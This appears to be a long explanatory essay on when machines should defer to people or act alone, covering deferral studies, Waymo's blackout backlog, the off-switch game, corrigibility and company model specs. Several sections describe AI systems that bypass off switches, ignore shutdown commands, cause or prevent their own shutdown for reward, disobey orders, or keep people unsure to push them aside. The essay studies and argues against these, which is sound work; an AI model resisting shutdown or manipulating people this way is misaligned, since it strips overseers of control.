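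A person's help is usually most valuable just before an action that nobody can undo. Suppose an agent is tidying a company's files and loses 2 points if it asks a person for help. If it takes one more step first, there is a 50% chance that it will still need to ask. If that step only copies files, the agent loses 1 point on average by waiting, so it should carry on. If the step deletes files and has a 5% chance of destroying something worth 100 points, the agent loses 1 + 5 = 6 points on average by waiting, so it should ask first.

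An agent that has yielded control must also know when to ask for it back. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, call the combined problem learning to yield and request control. They put a "novice" agent in unfamiliar versions of tasks it had mastered, with an expert available at a penalty. At each step, a coordination policy chose which of them controlled the novice's body. The policy was trained without the expert, as might happen if experts were too expensive to use in training.

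To choose a policy without the real expert, Danesh and colleagues used the ordinary novice in the expert's place, since it was good at the familiar tasks, and a deliberately undertrained copy in the novice's place. They compared 23 ways of producing policies in 19 environments, including grid puzzles, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all fell well short of the best policy the researchers could find by training directly on the test conditions. The experts were simulated, so the study avoided the delays and lapses of attention that real people would add. Agents can learn something about when to yield, but these results are a long way from showing that they can do it reliably in new situations.

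### Two players in a maze

Without special training, language models can choose whether to act themselves or involve a person. *Who Takes the Lead?* (Li, Liu and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well four of them do this in a small maze. The model and a person each controlled one figure, and the team won as soon as either figure reached the exit. Only one figure could move per turn. The model could move its own figure or give the person the move, with or without recommending a direction.

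The researchers controlled who was better placed by choosing where the figures started. One figure was always five moves from the exit, and the other was either five or seven moves away. They first tested the models alone. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Cohere's Command A+ and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 27B solved almost every maze, while Cohere's older Command R solved 22%. Four of the researchers then played 120 games each, 480 in total. The table shows how often each model gave the person the first move.

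| Model | Model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three stronger models mostly gave the move to whoever was closer, although nobody had told them the distances. Command R often involved its human partner, but the partner's position had little to do with when it did so, and fewer than half of the directions it proposed, for either figure, led towards the exit. A designer who counted only how often a model turned to its partner might still take Command R for the most cooperative of the four.

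No model opened a game by giving the person a move without a recommendation. Offering advice was reasonable because the model could see the whole maze, while the person could see only the area around their own figure. Even when the person was closer and so better placed to move, the model was better placed to choose the direction, and the person could ignore its advice. A fairer test of whether models are reluctant to give up the choice of direction would have to give the person information that the model lacks.

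The study is also too small for precise comparisons. With only four players, the statistical range for GPT 5.6 Sol's 82.5% runs from 60% to 100%. The players knew the purpose of the experiment, which used only one kind of task. The instructions called the partner a "teammate" and never mentioned that it was human, so the results don't show how models treat people in particular. Li and colleagues found that stronger models were more selective, but four models are too few to establish that greater ability caused the difference.

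### When the person cannot act in time

The strongest case for letting a machine take control is an emergency in which the person can't respond. Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are disoriented, concentrating on a target, or unconscious from a hard turn. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot. In 2014 the US Air Force began equipping F-16s with an automatic ground-collision avoidance system, which compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If a crash is imminent, the system rolls the aircraft upright, pulls up, and then returns control to the pilot.

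This system acts without permission because asking and waiting can take too long. Suppose an aircraft is 1,000 m above the ground, losing 200 m of height per second, and needs 600 m to pull out of the dive. The recovery has to start within two seconds. If the pilot needs three seconds to understand and answer a question, asking is as bad as doing nothing, however good the pilot's judgement.

The same reasoning limits when the system should act. Pilots fly low and dive steeply on purpose, so a system that took over early would often interrupt a deliberate manoeuvre. Its developers ranked avoiding harm and staying out of the pilot's way above preventing collisions. The system therefore waits until an alert pilot would normally already have pulled up, and the pilot can override it. By then the pilot very probably wants help, and missing a real emergency would do enormous harm, so both parts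 of Horvitz's calculation favour action.

This case is unusually clear because hardly any pilot wants to hit the ground, the terrain doesn't react to the aircraft, and the recovery lasts only a few seconds. Airliners have a similar collision-avoidance system, but it advises a crew who can still fly. Neither example gives much support for machine takeover where people disagree about the goal or have time to discuss it.

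### When help does not arrive

A machine that asks for help needs someone to answer, and many machines may ask at once. On December 20, 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and knocked out traffic lights across the city. Videos showed Waymo robotaxis stopped at intersections, some in the middle, with their hazard lights flashing as other drivers steered around them. Fortune reported that Waymo suspended service that evening and resumed it the next afternoon.

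The cars could mostly handle the blackout without help. They treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day. But a car would sometimes send remote staff a request to confirm that its choice was the safest. The blackout produced so many of these requests at once that a backlog formed, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

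A small excess of requests can cause long delays. Suppose 40 workers can each answer two requests a minute from cars that need help, or 80 in total. If 60 requests arrive each minute, the workers can keep up. If 100 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute. After half an hour, 600 cars are waiting, and the last one will wait seven and a half minutes. Stopped cars also block other cars, which may then need help themselves.

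A threshold that is right for one car can therefore be wrong for a fleet. In the LookOut example, a program that was 80% confident did best by asking, but when the penalty for asking rose by 3 points, it did better by acting. The numbers for a car would be very different because a wrong move could injure someone, but a longer queue also makes asking less valuable. Lower confidence is a harder case, because a program can do nothing with little harm, but a car that stops in the middle of a junction blocks traffic.

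Waymo replied that it had introduced the confirmation requests out of caution early in its deployment and was now adapting them to the size of its fleet. It began giving the cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions "more decisively". It also promised to improve its emergency plans and said it had directed cars to pull over when city officials asked residents to stay off the roads. Crossing more decisively is a sensible remedy for requests the cars could have resolved themselves, but it doesn't help when many cars need a person during an emergency they don't understand.

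Koopman, the safety researcher who had questioned Waymo's account of remote assistance, called the episode an "operational management failure" in Fortune's report. Koopman said the company couldn't help so many cars at once and should have suspended service as soon as the trouble started, and added that an earthquake could leave thousands of robotaxis blocking the roads.

In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith objects to what the cars do while they wait. Smith says that a car that pauses in a live traffic lane where a human driver wouldn't arguably belongs at SAE level 3, where a person must be ready to take over, instead of level 4. Before Waymo published its explanation, Smith suggested that the industry's methods for sorting and assigning requests might be inadequate, or that the cars might have rejected the advice they received. Smith also wants companies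 to plan for lost communications and overwhelmed staff, and to explain publicly what went wrong and which fixes they have made.

Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so the order in which staff answered could matter as much as how quickly they answered. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies a version of this problem in which several software agents direct their questions to the same person. Each agent lacks a piece of information and can search for it, ask for it, or work on other parts of its task. It can keep searching after it asks, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

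Each failed search makes the next less likely to succeed. If there is a 60% chance that the answer is in the records, and a search finds it half the time when it is there, the first search has a 30% chance of success. After one failure the chance drops to 21%, and after two to 14%. Eventually the agent should ask. An agent with other work may benefit from asking sooner because it can continue that work while it waits, whereas a robotaxi stopped at a dark signal has nothing else to do and loses all the time it spends in the queue.

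Wang and colleagues prove that no method that ranks questions by looking at each agent separately is always optimal, because the best question to answer first depends on all the others in the queue. Their method estimates how much any two tasks would delay each other by sharing the person. In 864 simulated cases with three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the best possible, and 18% to 31% below that of three standard rules for deciding when to ask. It also had the lowest average cost in a test with language-model agents doing purchasing tasks, though a script played the human.

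The method assumes that the person's answers are correct and that the chance of reaching the person stays the same over time. A blackout can lower that chance for every car at once, when the cars need the most help.

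## The case for human authority even when the machine is right

Giving each decision to whoever is better placed to make it works only if someone can tell who that is. If the machine makes this judgement, the same faulty estimate can lead it to choose a bad action and to conclude that it needn't ask anyone. To the people around it, a machine that is confidently wrong can look the same as one that is right. Some researchers therefore argue that people should be able to stop or correct a machine even when it knows better. The machine could still lead, as long as people kept that authority.

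### The doctor who has to ask

Critch and Krueger illustrate the principle with a patient, Allan, who is confined to bed but alert. His doctor, Betty, is confident that he should have an anaesthetic to help him sleep. She expects him to refuse, but the law requires his consent for it, so she must ask him and may not slip it in with his other medicines. Critch and Krueger want AI systems to defer in the same way on certain decisions, possibly even when the system can better predict what the person will later prefer.

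The consent rule protects Allan's right to decide what happens to his own body, a right he would have even if Betty never made mistakes. It also protects him from any mistakes she does make. A machine that gives someone medicine raises both concerns. The main concern with a machine that runs a city's electricity grid is mistakes, since no single resident has a right to decide for everyone.

The grid is also Critch and Krueger's example of how too much deference "could lead to catastrophic errors". If the system obeyed one person's order to shut down, many people could suffer or die, whereas Allan's refusal mainly affects Allan. The example shows that designers must decide who can stop the grid's software and what stopping involves, not that people should lose the power to stop it. Critch and Krueger point out that a car or an aircraft can't safely just stop steering. They treat shutdown as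 a kind of handoff, in which the machine leaves things in a state that a person can safely take over. The grid's software could hand control to human operators without cutting the power, and could require more than one of them to confirm the order.

Authority to stop a machine is also narrower than authority to command it. Allan can refuse the anaesthetic, but he can't order Betty to give him an overdose. A person could likewise have the authority to stop a machine without the authority to make it do harm.

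### The off-switch game

In a 1951 radio talk, the mathematician Alan Turing imagined people keeping machines subservient by "turning off the power at strategic moments". A capable machine might have a reason to prevent this even if nobody had programmed it to preserve itself. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

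*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot does better by leaving its off switch working. The robot tries to do what is best for a person but is unsure how much a proposed action is worth to that person. It can bypass the switch and act at once, switch itself off, which is worth 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the person, who knows what the action is worth, either allows it or switches the robot off.

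Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. The average values are:

acting at once: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = 2

waiting for a faultless person: 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never gains by bypassing its off switch when the person overseeing it makes no mistakes. If the robot thinks its action could turn out either good or bad, it does worse by bypassing the switch than by waiting for the person to decide, because the person blocks the action exactly when it would do harm.

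The proof requires the person's choice to depend on what the action is worth. If the person pressed the switch at random half the time, waiting would be worth 1 (half of 2), so the robot would do better to act.

Most people are neither faultless nor random. Suppose the person makes the wrong choice at a rate *e*, sometimes blocking a good action and sometimes allowing a bad one. Waiting is then worth

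0.6 × 10 × (1 − *e*) + 0.4 × (−10) × *e* = 6 − 10*e*

With an error rate of 10%, waiting is worth 5. At 40% it is worth 2, the same as acting at once, and above 40% it is worth less. A fixed error rate is a simplification. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the noisily rational model, in which people err less often when more is at stake. Someone who errs 27% of the time when an action would gain or lose 10 points would err only 5% of the time if it would gain or lose 30.

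The robot's confidence matters as much as the person's reliability. If the action is good with probability *p* and the person's error rate is *e*, acting is worth 20*p* − 10 and waiting is worth 10*p* − 10*e*, so waiting is better only when *e* is less than 1 − *p*. A robot that is 60% sure should wait for anyone who errs less than 40% of the time, but one that is 99% sure should wait only for someone who errs less than 1% of the time. This is close to Mozannar and Sontag's rule for learning to defer.

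This result is sometimes sensible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a driverless car taking a toddler alone to preschool, where giving the child an off switch would be irresponsible. But a robot following the same calculation would also bypass the switch when it is confident and wrong, which is when people most need the switch to work.

Designers could try to prevent this by making the robot less sure of itself, but a robot that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants is less useful. In the simulations, this loss grew with the number of actions available to the robot. The game also assumes that the person's choice is the robot's only source of information about what the action is worth. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with another source might do better to disable the switch, learn what it needs, and then decide.

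### When disobedience helps

A robot that receives many orders from a person can gradually learn what they want, and then recognise an order that doesn't fit. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that always obeys with one that infers the person's preferences from their orders and acts on its estimate. In this comparison, the person knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order.

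A robot that always obeys can never do better than its orders. Milli and colleagues prove that when a person makes mistakes, a robot with an accurate model of that person does better on average by inferring what they want, but only if it sometimes disobeys. The gain is eventually larger with people who make more mistakes, but it takes longer to appear because it is harder to infer what they want from their orders. As the robot learns, it obeys less, until it follows only the orders that are best for the person.

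These results change if the robot's model of human values leaves something out. For example, a cleaning robot might know that people care about speed and tidiness but not that they care about noise. To avoid waking the baby in the nursery, its owner tells it to take a slower route past the kitchen. That route leaves the house no tidier, so the robot treats the order as a mistake and drives past the nursery.

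In simulations by Milli and colleagues, robots whose models were missing features like this were less obedient than they should have been, and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included extra, irrelevant features were more obedient than necessary but still did better than robots that always obeyed. A designer who doesn't know exactly what people care about should therefore include too many features in the model rather than too few.

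A robot can also test its model before relying on it. In one version of this test, the robot obeys the first ten orders and checks whether its model can explain each one separately. A model with the right features nearly always can. If the model can't explain too many of the orders, the robot keeps obeying. Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide intelligently when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience".

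### Errors the machine doesn't know about

*Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) objects that a robot's uncertainty protects people only if the rest of its software is correct. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, a robot learns a person's goals while helping to achieve them.

Carey's robot chooses between a safe action worth 1 and a risky action worth 2 in half of cases and −50 in the other half. Only the person knows which case applies. There is also a 10% chance that the programmers have made a sign error that causes the robot to score the −50 outcome as +54. The robot's calculations don't account for this possibility.

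A faulty robot always takes the risky action, whatever the person tells it, because that action looks better to it in both cases. This leads to disaster 5% of the time, which subtracts 2.5 points on average. The other 95% of the time, the person gains at most 2 points, which adds no more than 1.9 to the average, so the person is better off without the robot. A shutdown command doesn't help if the robot weighs it like any other advice, because a faulty robot calculates that it should keep going.

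The outcome improves if the programmers make the robot obey the shutdown command without weighing it. The person can order the safe action and then order a shutdown if the robot disobeys. This strategy is worth 1 when the robot works properly and 0 when it is faulty, or 0.9 on average. But if the robot can take a route where the shutdown command isn't available, a faulty robot will take it and cause the disaster.

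Carey also describes a fault that the test used by Milli and colleagues would miss. Suppose the software records a good action and a bad one under the same name and always carries out the bad one. It would appear to predict the person's choices perfectly during the trial period, then do the wrong thing every time afterwards. If the good action were shutting down, the robot could permanently ignore instructions to shut down.

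Carey chose these errors to make a point, so they aren't evidence of how often such faults would occur, but they show that the off-switch theorem can't serve as a guarantee. People want an off switch partly in case the programmers have described human values wrongly, and the theorem assumes the description is correct. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that overrides the rest of the software and is simple enough for engineers to verify. The rest of the software should have no incentive to damage or avoid it.

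### When the machine knows something the person doesn't

The original game also assumes that the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption and finds that an AI may do better to act without asking, even when the person is perfectly rational and both want the same result.

In the paper's example, an AI helps someone delete files. Only the person knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the AI knows which version the deletion code was written for. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

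| | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Computer runs version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Computer runs version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, a person with version 1.0 should refuse, because running the code would be worth −1 on average. A person with version 2.0 should agree, because running it would be worth 2. This policy is worth 1 on average.

The pair does better if the AI runs old-version code at once and asks only about new-version code. Running the old code is worth 1 on average. When the AI asks, the person can infer that the code is for the new version, but only because the AI doesn't always ask. The person then agrees only if the computer runs version 2.0, so asking is worth 2.5 on average. The overall average rises to 1.75.

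Giving the person more information can make the AI ask less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when the person knows only the first digit of the version number, but when the person knows the full number, the best arrangement is for the AI to run one kind of code without asking. Garber and colleagues also show that letting the AI send one more short message can change its best policy from always asking to almost never asking.

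Garber and colleagues prove that if the AI can tell the person everything it knows, it can always defer without losing anything. In the file example, a person who knew the type of code would approve the two good combinations and reject the two bad ones, for an average of 2, which is better than the 1.75 from letting the AI act alone on old-version code. So when a machine knows something the person doesn't, it should try to explain it before considering acting without permission. The argument for acting alone is stronger when the information is too complicated to explain or there isn't time. Garber and colleagues assume that asking has no drawbacks, which would not be true in an emergency.

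### Correction as a fixed commitment

In the off-switch game, the robot accepts correction because it calculates that doing so is best. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, wanted a machine that would accept correction however confident it was in its goals. A corrigible machine, in their account, lets its programmers change it or turn it off, and preferably helps them. It doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It repairs its safety measures if they break, or at least reports the fault, and it makes sure any new systems it builds are corrigible too.

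Soares and colleagues argued that uncertainty about values isn't enough to produce this behaviour. They imagine programmers who tell a machine to maximise people's inner satisfaction, assuming they can complain if it does something alarming. The machine may be uncertain whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and it will try to find out. But it will resist anyone who tries to stop it from drugging people, because it is certain about the goal itself.

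They also rejected penalizing the machine for deception or for blocking the switch, since a capable machine would still benefit from finding a trick the penalties didn't cover. They compared adding such penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element to compete with the heating coil.

Rewarding the machine for accepting shutdown is also difficult. In an invented example, normal operation is worth 10 points to a machine, there is a 30% chance that someone will press its shutdown button, and the machine can give up 1 point to decide whether the button is pressed.

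| Reward for shutting down | Leave the button alone | Prevent the press | Cause the press |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 8.2 | 9 | 3 |
| 10 | 10 | 9 | 9 |
| 16 | 11.8 | 9 | 15 |

If the reward for being shut down is too low, the machine gains by preventing shutdown, and if it is too high, the machine gains by causing it, perhaps by behaving badly enough to alarm its programmers. Humans keep control of the shutdown button only if the reward is close to the value of normal operation.

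A method called utility indifference adjusts the reward for shutdown as circumstances change, so that the machine always values being shut down as much as continuing to run. Soares and colleagues found two serious problems with the version they examined. The first is that a machine that loses nothing by being shut down has no reason to stay easy to shut down. If it writes software for heavy machinery on a building site, it won't accept even a slight inconvenience to make that machinery obey the shutdown button.

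The other problem is that the machine plans as if the button will never be pressed. Suppose it earns 10 points if a coin lands heads and nothing if it lands tails. Watching the toss is worth 5 points on average. But suppose the machine builds a small arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. Now the button stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the machine values this plan at 10. In a less trivial setting, it might take wild gambles and arrange its own shutdown whenever they failed.

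Soares and colleagues left the problem open. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) still listed indifference and uncertainty as separate approaches, along with building agents that behave as if shutdown were certain not to happen. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) proves that no single reward score can meet all of Soares and colleagues' shutdown requirements across a broad class of problems in which the agent can also tamper with its own reward. It proposes several scores in strict order, so that the agent considers the task only after satisfying the safety objectives. Somebody still has to choose the objectives and define them correctly, as with Censi and colleagues' rulebooks for driverless cars.

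A machine committed to always accepting correction will sometimes let people stop it when it is right, and will lose the gains that Milli and colleagues found from disobedience. That loss is easiest to justify when the machine can do great harm, people can't check its reasoning, and stopping it is safe, but it is hard to justify in the case of the toddler in the car.

### What companies ask of their models

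OpenAI publishes a document called the Model Spec, which describes how its models should respond to human authority. *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that benefiting humanity is OpenAI's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". OpenAI wants its models to follow a chain of command instead, even when some people would disagree with the result. It argues that if it trained models to choose which instructions to obey based on OpenAI's view of what is good for society, it would be judging moral questions for everyone. This argument is closer to Allan's right to refuse than to the off-switch game, because it would apply even if the model's judgement were good.

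OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on October 29, 2026, asks models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while "remaining faithful to human intent and oversight". Developers direct the model within limits OpenAI sets, and users direct it within limits developers set, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). The Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *OpenAI、AIの行動指針「Model Spec」改定* (2026) that the revision also added a principle that models should cooperate when people monitor, correct or stop them.

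Under the new Spec, models should work out what people intend instead of following instructions literally. This makes them more like the robot in Milli and colleagues' study that inferred what people wanted, which did well when it had a complete model of human values but badly when that model was incomplete. The principle about stopping matters more for such an AI model because it lets people stop the model when it misreads them.

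Microsoft emphasizes control even more. Mustafa Suleyman, who leads its AI division, has described the company's aim as "humanist" superintelligence that remains subordinate and controllable, according to Digital Watch's *Suleyman sets limits for safer superintelligence at Microsoft*. In September 2026 the company published a draft code of conduct for its models. THE Journal, an education technology magazine, reported that the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. Under the draft, models must accept shutdown and must fail a task rather than work around the rules.

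Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for its Claude models separates accepting correction from agreeing with it. Claude should not undermine the ability of the people responsible for it to correct it, retrain it or shut it down. It may object openly and refuse to take part in something it considers seriously unethical, but it may not resist through deception or sabotage. The constitution also recommends checking with a person before a destructive step.

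All three companies want their models to accept being stopped, but they emphasise different things a model should do before that point. OpenAI emphasises working out what people intend, Microsoft's draft tells a model to give up on the task if it can't finish within the rules, and Anthropic gives models the most room to object openly. Allowing objections fits well with Garber and colleagues' result, because a model that explains why it disagrees may give people the information they lack, though it must then let them decide.

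These documents set out what the companies want, but their models may not behave accordingly. *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that OpenAI acknowledged its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. Whether trained deference carries over to unfamiliar situations is a separate question. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the revision similar in philosophy and practice to the previous version. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations already point to the same answer, so the examples don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. An order that the model has good reason to think is wrong would be a difficult case.

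## Whether people take advantage of machines that always give way

A machine that lets people stop it still has to get across junctions. Always giving way is the simpler rule, and it works if people mostly take turns anyway. But if people learn to push ahead of machines that always give way, that would be a strong reason to have the machines negotiate instead.

### Why people might stop waiting

Millard-Ball, a planning researcher, predicts in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians will be able to cross in front of self-driving cars "with impunity". The piece summarises Millard-Ball's journal article, which appeared in print in 2018. On most streets today, pedestrians wait for cars even where the law gives pedestrians priority, because they would be hurt far worse in a collision and can't be sure that the driver is sober and watching the road. A self-driving car removes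 most of that doubt about the driver.

Suppose stepping out now saves a pedestrian 10 seconds, and the pedestrian considers being hit as bad as losing a million seconds. If one human driver in 10,000 would fail to stop, the risk is as bad as losing 100 seconds, so it's better to wait. If only one self-driving car in a million would fail to stop, the risk is as bad as losing 1 second, so it's better to step out.

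The prediction holds only where the car has enough room to brake. On January 23, 2026, a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old crossing midblock in a school zone in Santa Monica, according to the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026).

To take advantage of a self-driving car, people also have to recognise it as one. *Game Theoretic Analysis of Road User Safety Scenarios Involving Autonomous Vehicles* (Michieli and Badia, 2018) models a cyclist who meets a vehicle at a crossing and can tell whether it is self-driving. In the simulated equilibrium, the cyclist always rides on in front of a self-driving car, because it always stops, but yields to a human driver about 94% of the time.

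Michieli and Badia then change the law so that the car has priority and cyclists pay a fine for crossing out of turn. In this version the cyclist waits. The fine lowers the score for riding past a car that stops from 20 to 5, which would still beat the original score of 3 for waiting. But they also raise the score for waiting to 15, because waiting is now the correct behaviour. The result therefore depends on cyclists caring about obeying the law as well as about the fine.

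Bolder pedestrians aren't necessarily a problem. Millard-Ball suggests that cities could respond with fences and stricter enforcement against jaywalking, or redesign their central streets for people on foot. The Changing Lanes essay *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* is more pessimistic. It predicts that cities will celebrate the change at first, until cyclists stop checking before they merge and delivery drivers double-park in front of robotaxis.

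### Sequential Chicken with a real vehicle

In one-shot chicken, each side chooses once, but a real approach lasts several seconds and each side can watch the other. Sequential Chicken, which Fox and colleagues introduced in 2018, divides the approach into turns. A pedestrian and a vehicle move along two lines of squares that cross. On each turn, both choose at the same moment whether to advance one square (slow) or two (fast). Each wants to get past the crossing point early, but both lose many seconds if they reach it together.

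The software solves the game backwards. It starts with positions at the crossing point, where the outcome is known, and uses their values to find the best choices one turn earlier. It repeats this until it reaches the start. While the two sides are tied, each should slow down with a probability that rises towards one half as they get closer. Once one side slows and the other doesn't, the faster one goes first.

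For example, someone who slows with a probability of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% on four successive turns has about a 70% chance of having yielded by the end. The remaining 30% chance that they don't yield gives the other side a reason to do so. A vehicle that plays this game therefore always keeps some chance, possibly very small, of not slowing down.

In *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, Soni and Fox (2026) report the first test of the game with a real self-driving vehicle. Twenty-seven volunteers each made 20 crossings in front of a small vehicle that carried only a safety operator, who held down a handle and could stop the vehicle by letting go. Whenever the pedestrian and the vehicle were on course to arrive together, the vehicle's software chose "fast" or "slow" every half second, using the probabilities from the game's solution.

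The recordings contained 572 conflict states, meaning moments when the two were on course to collide. The pedestrian went first in 57% of them. The chance that a pedestrian had yielded rose from around zero at 4 metres from the crossing point to almost 100% close to it, much as the model predicts. The model fitted best with a crash counted as a loss of only 3 seconds.

That is a tiny penalty. In the earlier one-shot game, where yielding loses 2 seconds, each side goes 2% of the time if the crash penalty is 100 seconds and 67% of the time if it is 3 seconds.

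The safety precautions probably explain much of this. The vehicle's top speed was 0.2 m/s, about a seventh of normal walking speed, and the pedestrians had to take small steps to slow down in proportion. A bump at that speed would be unlikely to hurt anyone. The operator made three emergency stops, and each time the pedestrian admitted to testing the operator and said they would otherwise have been less aggressive. The 3 seconds therefore can't be the amount of time people would give up to avoid a real collision.

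Soni and Fox suggest that the figure may partly reflect the discomfort of having a vehicle come too close. If so, a slow delivery robot could discourage people from pushing in without putting them in danger. But the experiment can't separate the effect of discomfort from the effect of trust in the operator.

The 57% figure is also weak evidence about whether pedestrians or vehicles have the advantage. The operator started the vehicle closer to the crossing point after each crossing the pedestrian won, and further away after each one the pedestrian lost. This produced more close contests, but it also pushed the results towards an even split. The study shows that people will negotiate with a vehicle that negotiates, but it doesn't test Millard-Ball's prediction, because no volunteer faced a vehicle that always yielded.

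### A car that retaliates

In *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), Cooper, Lee and colleagues tested a car that always backed down. In an online game, a person and a self-driving car approached a one-lane bridge from opposite ends, and whichever started closer had right-of-way. Each person played 20 rounds and earned 13 cents a round, minus 1 cent for every two seconds they took.

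For the 18 people in the control group, the car tried to cross when it had the right of way but reversed off the bridge if the person drove onto it. Cooper and colleagues counted forcing the car to reverse as bullying, along with blocking it until the round ended.

For the other 37 people, the car behaved the same way until the person bullied it. It then sounded its horn, and in the next round it retaliated by driving onto the bridge first, regardless of right-of-way. It blocked the person for about 18 seconds while honking, so they could earn at most 2 cents. After any round in which the person respected right-of-way, the car went back to cooperating.

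The researchers called this a Stackelberg punishment. The car holds the other player's earnings below a chosen limit while giving up as little as possible of its own. In the simplified game they used for the calculation, going first was worth about 12 cents to the person and going second about 10. A person who bullied the car therefore gained about 2 cents, then lost at least 8 in the next round.

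About 15% of each group never bullied the car. The table shows what the others did.

| | Bullied once, then stopped | Bullied more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Car always backed down | 0 | 16 |
| Car retaliated | 14 | 17 |

Most people who faced retaliation stopped taking advantage of the car after a few rounds. One participant in the control group described the car as "completely submissive". Only 32% of that group thought their own driving had been fair, compared with 73% of the group that faced retaliation. Many people in the control group evidently knew they were taking advantage of the car and continued anyway.

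This is the clearest evidence that people exploit a machine that always gives way, but the game made exploitation easy because it paid people to hurry, nobody could get hurt, and no passenger was waiting in the other car. Cooper and colleagues didn't test retaliation without the horn, although they noticed that people struggled to understand the car's behaviour when it was silent.

Retaliation would be harder to use on a street. The bridge car met the same person 20 times in a row, but a robotaxi that slowed down to punish a driver might never meet that driver again. It would also delay everyone behind it. The cars in a fleet could share records of who had pushed in, but then a company would be tracking strangers to discipline them.

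### Keeping people unsure

The 2016 planner that let a car influence other drivers assumed that they would respond the same way every time. Sagheb, Parekh and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction*, looked for a method that would keep working as people learned. In one study, 11 participants walked back and forth across a room to fetch blocks while a drone crossed their path. Each person encountered each of two versions of the drone 25 times.

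One version of the drone used leader-follower planning and always backed away when the person came within a fixed distance. The other version switched at random between backing away early and waiting until the person was very close. The second version's software scored each action by the drone's progress plus a bonus for keeping the person unsure of the drone's goal.

The bonus used entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If the person thinks the drone is equally likely to be cautious or bold, their uncertainty is 1 bit. If they are 90% sure it is cautious, their uncertainty is about 0.47 bits. The drone therefore scored better when its movements didn't reveal whether it was cautious or bold.

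The unpredictable drone spent significantly less time reversing to let people pass than the predictable one. Participants seemed to insist on going first more often as they got used to the predictable drone, but the increase in its reversing time between the first eight encounters and the last eight wasn't statistically significant. The study is therefore better evidence that uncertainty kept people yielding than that they learned to exploit predictability.

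In a second study, 20 people drove alongside an automated car in a simulator. A fuller version of the method kept influencing them over 30 encounters on a highway and 30 at an intersection. They found the car using this method harder to predict and felt they had to change their own driving more. Adding random noise to the older planner's movements influenced them less, so erratic driving alone doesn't explain the result.

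A serious ethical objection to this approach is that it works by hiding what the machine will do, and the person loses time so that the machine can save some. The burden would probably fall most heavily on frail or nervous people, who have the most reason to wait when they are unsure. The approach also gives up the predictability of fixed rules. Sagheb and colleagues themselves warn that unregulated influence will harm people, and that cars that keep merging in front of drivers may make those drivers more aggressive.

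They also point out that robots can't avoid influencing people, because drivers may learn to be aggressive around a car that always yields. That is a good reason to plan for long-term effects, but it doesn't justify concealment. The bridge car reduced bullying with a rule that people could learn and a horn that sounded when they broke it.

A designer could instead leave people unsure only about who will go first, while making clear that the machine will always stop before it hits someone. This is safer, but it brings back Millard-Ball's problem, because a pedestrian who is certain that the car will stop has little reason to wait for it.

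### Waymo's more assertive driving

Waymo's cars used to always let the other driver go first when both reached a four-way stop at the same time, according to Wall Street Journal reporter Katherine Bindley in WRVO's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025). They were less polite to pedestrians in Fowler's crossing test, which Ionescu reported in 2024 and which came before most accounts of the cars becoming less deferential.

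In 2025 Waymo said it had been making its cars "confidently assertive". Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management at the company, said this was necessary for expanding in San Francisco because passive cars disrupt traffic (Bindley, 2025, *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies*). A car that hesitates too long holds people up even if nobody is exploiting it, so Waymo's decision isn't evidence that people take advantage of passive cars.

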